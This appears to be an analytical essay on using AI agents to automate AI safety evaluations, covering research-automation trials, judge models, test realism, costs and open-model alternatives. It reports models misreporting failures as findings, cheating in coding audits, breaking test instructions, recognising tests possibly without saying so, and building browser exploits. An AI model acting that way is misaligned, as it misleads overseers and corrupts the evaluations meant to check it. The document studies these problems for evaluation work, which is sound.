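The engineering was the easy part of those two projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the main research questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars in credits and computing. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both attempts.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, explains what went wrong. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. When automated reviews pointed out real problems, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of changing their approach. They stopped with more than half of their API budget unspent.

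The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts. Some members of the team acknowledge that they are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, although they recruited collaborators who disagreed. Owen (2026) also answers no in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a separate test by Epoch AI.

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague, and 100% means that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October 2026. On every task, the work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

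One of the errors would be serious in a safety evaluation. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An agent that made the same mistake in a test of biological knowledge would report that a dangerous model was safe.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the staff standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, a large gain on its predecessor in under a month, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

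Agents can still save time without scoring 100%. Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably, and the organisation now partly automates that step. Agents have made similar progress on paid freelance work, from a lower base. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 did 15.8% of projects at least as well as a paid professional, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. The projects were in fields such as architecture and video editing, so the trend is more relevant to safety work than the percentage is.

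### Judges with the same faults

A judge model can miss faults it shares with the model it is marking. If both have learned to treat confident flattery as helpful, the judge may give it a good score. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Using several judges helps only if they differ. Apollo Research (2026) found that Anthropic's models give very similar scores, and that averaging scores from several companies' models works better than asking one model repeatedly. Anthropic's January comparison followed this approach, with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

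Open models may share more faults with these judges than one would expect of models from different companies. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, as a US official has alleged, a Claude judge might overlook faults that Kimi learned from Claude. Testers could check for this by having people grade a random sample of the transcripts that the judge passed, as well as those it flagged.

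### Models that recognise the test

Automated conversations often contain clues that they are fake, such as a user who behaves oddly or a secret that turns up too conveniently. Models often detect these clues, as Kimi K3 did in Agarwal's audit.

Anthropic rewrote the seeds to include more believable detail and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models said they suspected a test by a median of 47.3%. Nobody knows how often the models still recognise a test without saying so. The changes also caused some models to miss the temptation that the scenario was built around, because it was buried in ordinary material.

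Audits of coding agents look especially artificial. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured how often Petri's transcripts could pass for real use. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. The tested models cheated about as often in both cases, so the artificial setting may not have distorted the result much for this behaviour.

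Outside testers will find this remedy harder to apply to open models. Anthropic knows the instructions and software that surround Claude in its own products, but thousands of companies run Kimi or Qwen privately with instructions that nobody else sees. Testers would need some of those companies to share examples. Because the weights are open, testers could also look for the internal pattern that accompanies recognition and suppress it during the test.

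### Who gains most from cheap labour

Supporters of automation say it should help small groups most, because they lack staff. A volunteer with a full-time job can't write 170 scenarios and hold each conversation by hand, but can start an automated audit and leave it running overnight. The cost of a given level of AI performance is also falling faster than costs did for any earlier transformative technology, according to research summarised by Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

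If agents halved the staff time in the middle estimate, an evaluation would cost $322,000 instead of $472,000, and a year's testing about $9 million instead of $13.2 million. Such savings have a limit because the parts of a job that nobody has sped up come to determine how long it takes, a general point that AI as Normal Technology makes using Amdahl's law. If agents did 60% of an evaluation a hundred times faster and people did the rest at the old speed, the whole evaluation would still take about 41% as long as before.

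Developers of more capable models have the same agents and far more money to run them. FrontierML, a test described in *Import AI 481* (Clark, 2026), gave agents $10, $50 or $200 to spend on each of 21 machine-learning tasks. Stronger agents reliably produced better models when they had more to spend. A company with a billion-dollar computing budget can exploit that in a way EleutherAI can't. Stewart also reports that spending on coding agents is rising rapidly inside OpenAI.

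Capability work may also be easier to automate than safety work. An agent can check whether a script runs faster or a model scores higher, and keep trying until it does, but it has no such score for whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure, so testers need to invent harder tests as well as rerun old ones.

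Testers don't have to spend as much as developers, because running known tests on 28 model families a year is a limited job. Much of it is engineering with checkable results, which is the kind of work AI agents do best. Automation is therefore likely to help routine evaluation keep up, but to help much less with alignment research, where the hard part is knowing which experiment would settle a question. Even the routine work would grow if agents let Moonshot release a model every six weeks instead of every twelve.

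Cheap agents could also overwhelm the people who receive their findings. An agent could write as many plausible reports overnight as the DEF CON judges received in two days. lm-eval's maintainers already had a long backlog in 2025. If agents send the reports, other agents will have to check them first, and maintainers may accept only reports that include a record reproducing the fault. Even accurate reports do little good until someone fixes the flaws, and software fixes already lag far behind discoveries.

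### Relying on closed models

Independent testers mostly depend on closed models for this labour. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends a strong model as auditor and the strongest available model as judge, and its examples use Claude for both. Anthropic, which sells closed models, thus supplies the main parts of Petri, a tool that people use to test its open competitors. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that others would see the results as neutral, but it still owns the judge model used in those examples.

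The models' owners can change their prices. Price changes have often helped testers so far, since Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1, but a small group can't budget several years ahead on a price that another company sets. Owners can also close accounts. Meridian Labs warns that providers may block users who generate too many harmful requests, as OpenAI did to the auditor of Kimi K3. When an owner retires a model that testers use as a judge, scores from its replacement aren't comparable with the old ones unless someone runs both judges on the same transcripts.

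Restrictions can also affect harmless research. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work for *Deep Ignorance*, uses Claude agents around the clock to run his experiments. He reports that Fable's safeguards against some kinds of AI research have begun to flag his work on training efficiency, so he has to go back to the weaker Opus. He does not yet know how much this will slow him down, and he can still use Fable to launch and monitor his training runs without trouble.

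### Open models as a reserve

O'Brien has suggested that open models could supply research labour if access to closed ones became scarce. He mentioned this in passing, while warning that developers of open models had neglected tamper-resistant safeguards, and has not explained how it would work.

The best open models are probably good enough to do some of the missing work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. This is skilled security work, and the model did it without human help. The same ability is a reason to worry about the model, so open models become more able to help with safety research as they become more dangerous.

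Testers can keep using the same downloaded model as a judge for years, so an open judge is worth having even while closed models are easy to get. If one hosting company closes a tester's account, another can offer the same weights.

The reserve would be less useful in a general shortage of computing power, because the demand that made closed models scarce would also raise the price of the processors that open models run on. The 24 processors needed to hold Kimi K3 cost about $2,300 a day at $4 an hour each, enough for nearly three full Petri audits with Fable 5.2. A small group would do better to rent from a host, but hosts would also raise their prices in a shortage. Guaranteed time on a public supercomputer such as Isambard would be better protection.

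Open models may also not be good enough for the work. Gpt-oss-120b was a poor judge in 2025, and GLM-5.3 has broken a test's instructions to reach correct answers, so testers would have to check its research closely. Newer open models may be much better judges, and Petri's users can test this by having one rescore old transcripts, without running the conversations again. If an open model's scores matched people's about as well as Claude's do, testers could use it for routine marking and keep the closed models for harder work.
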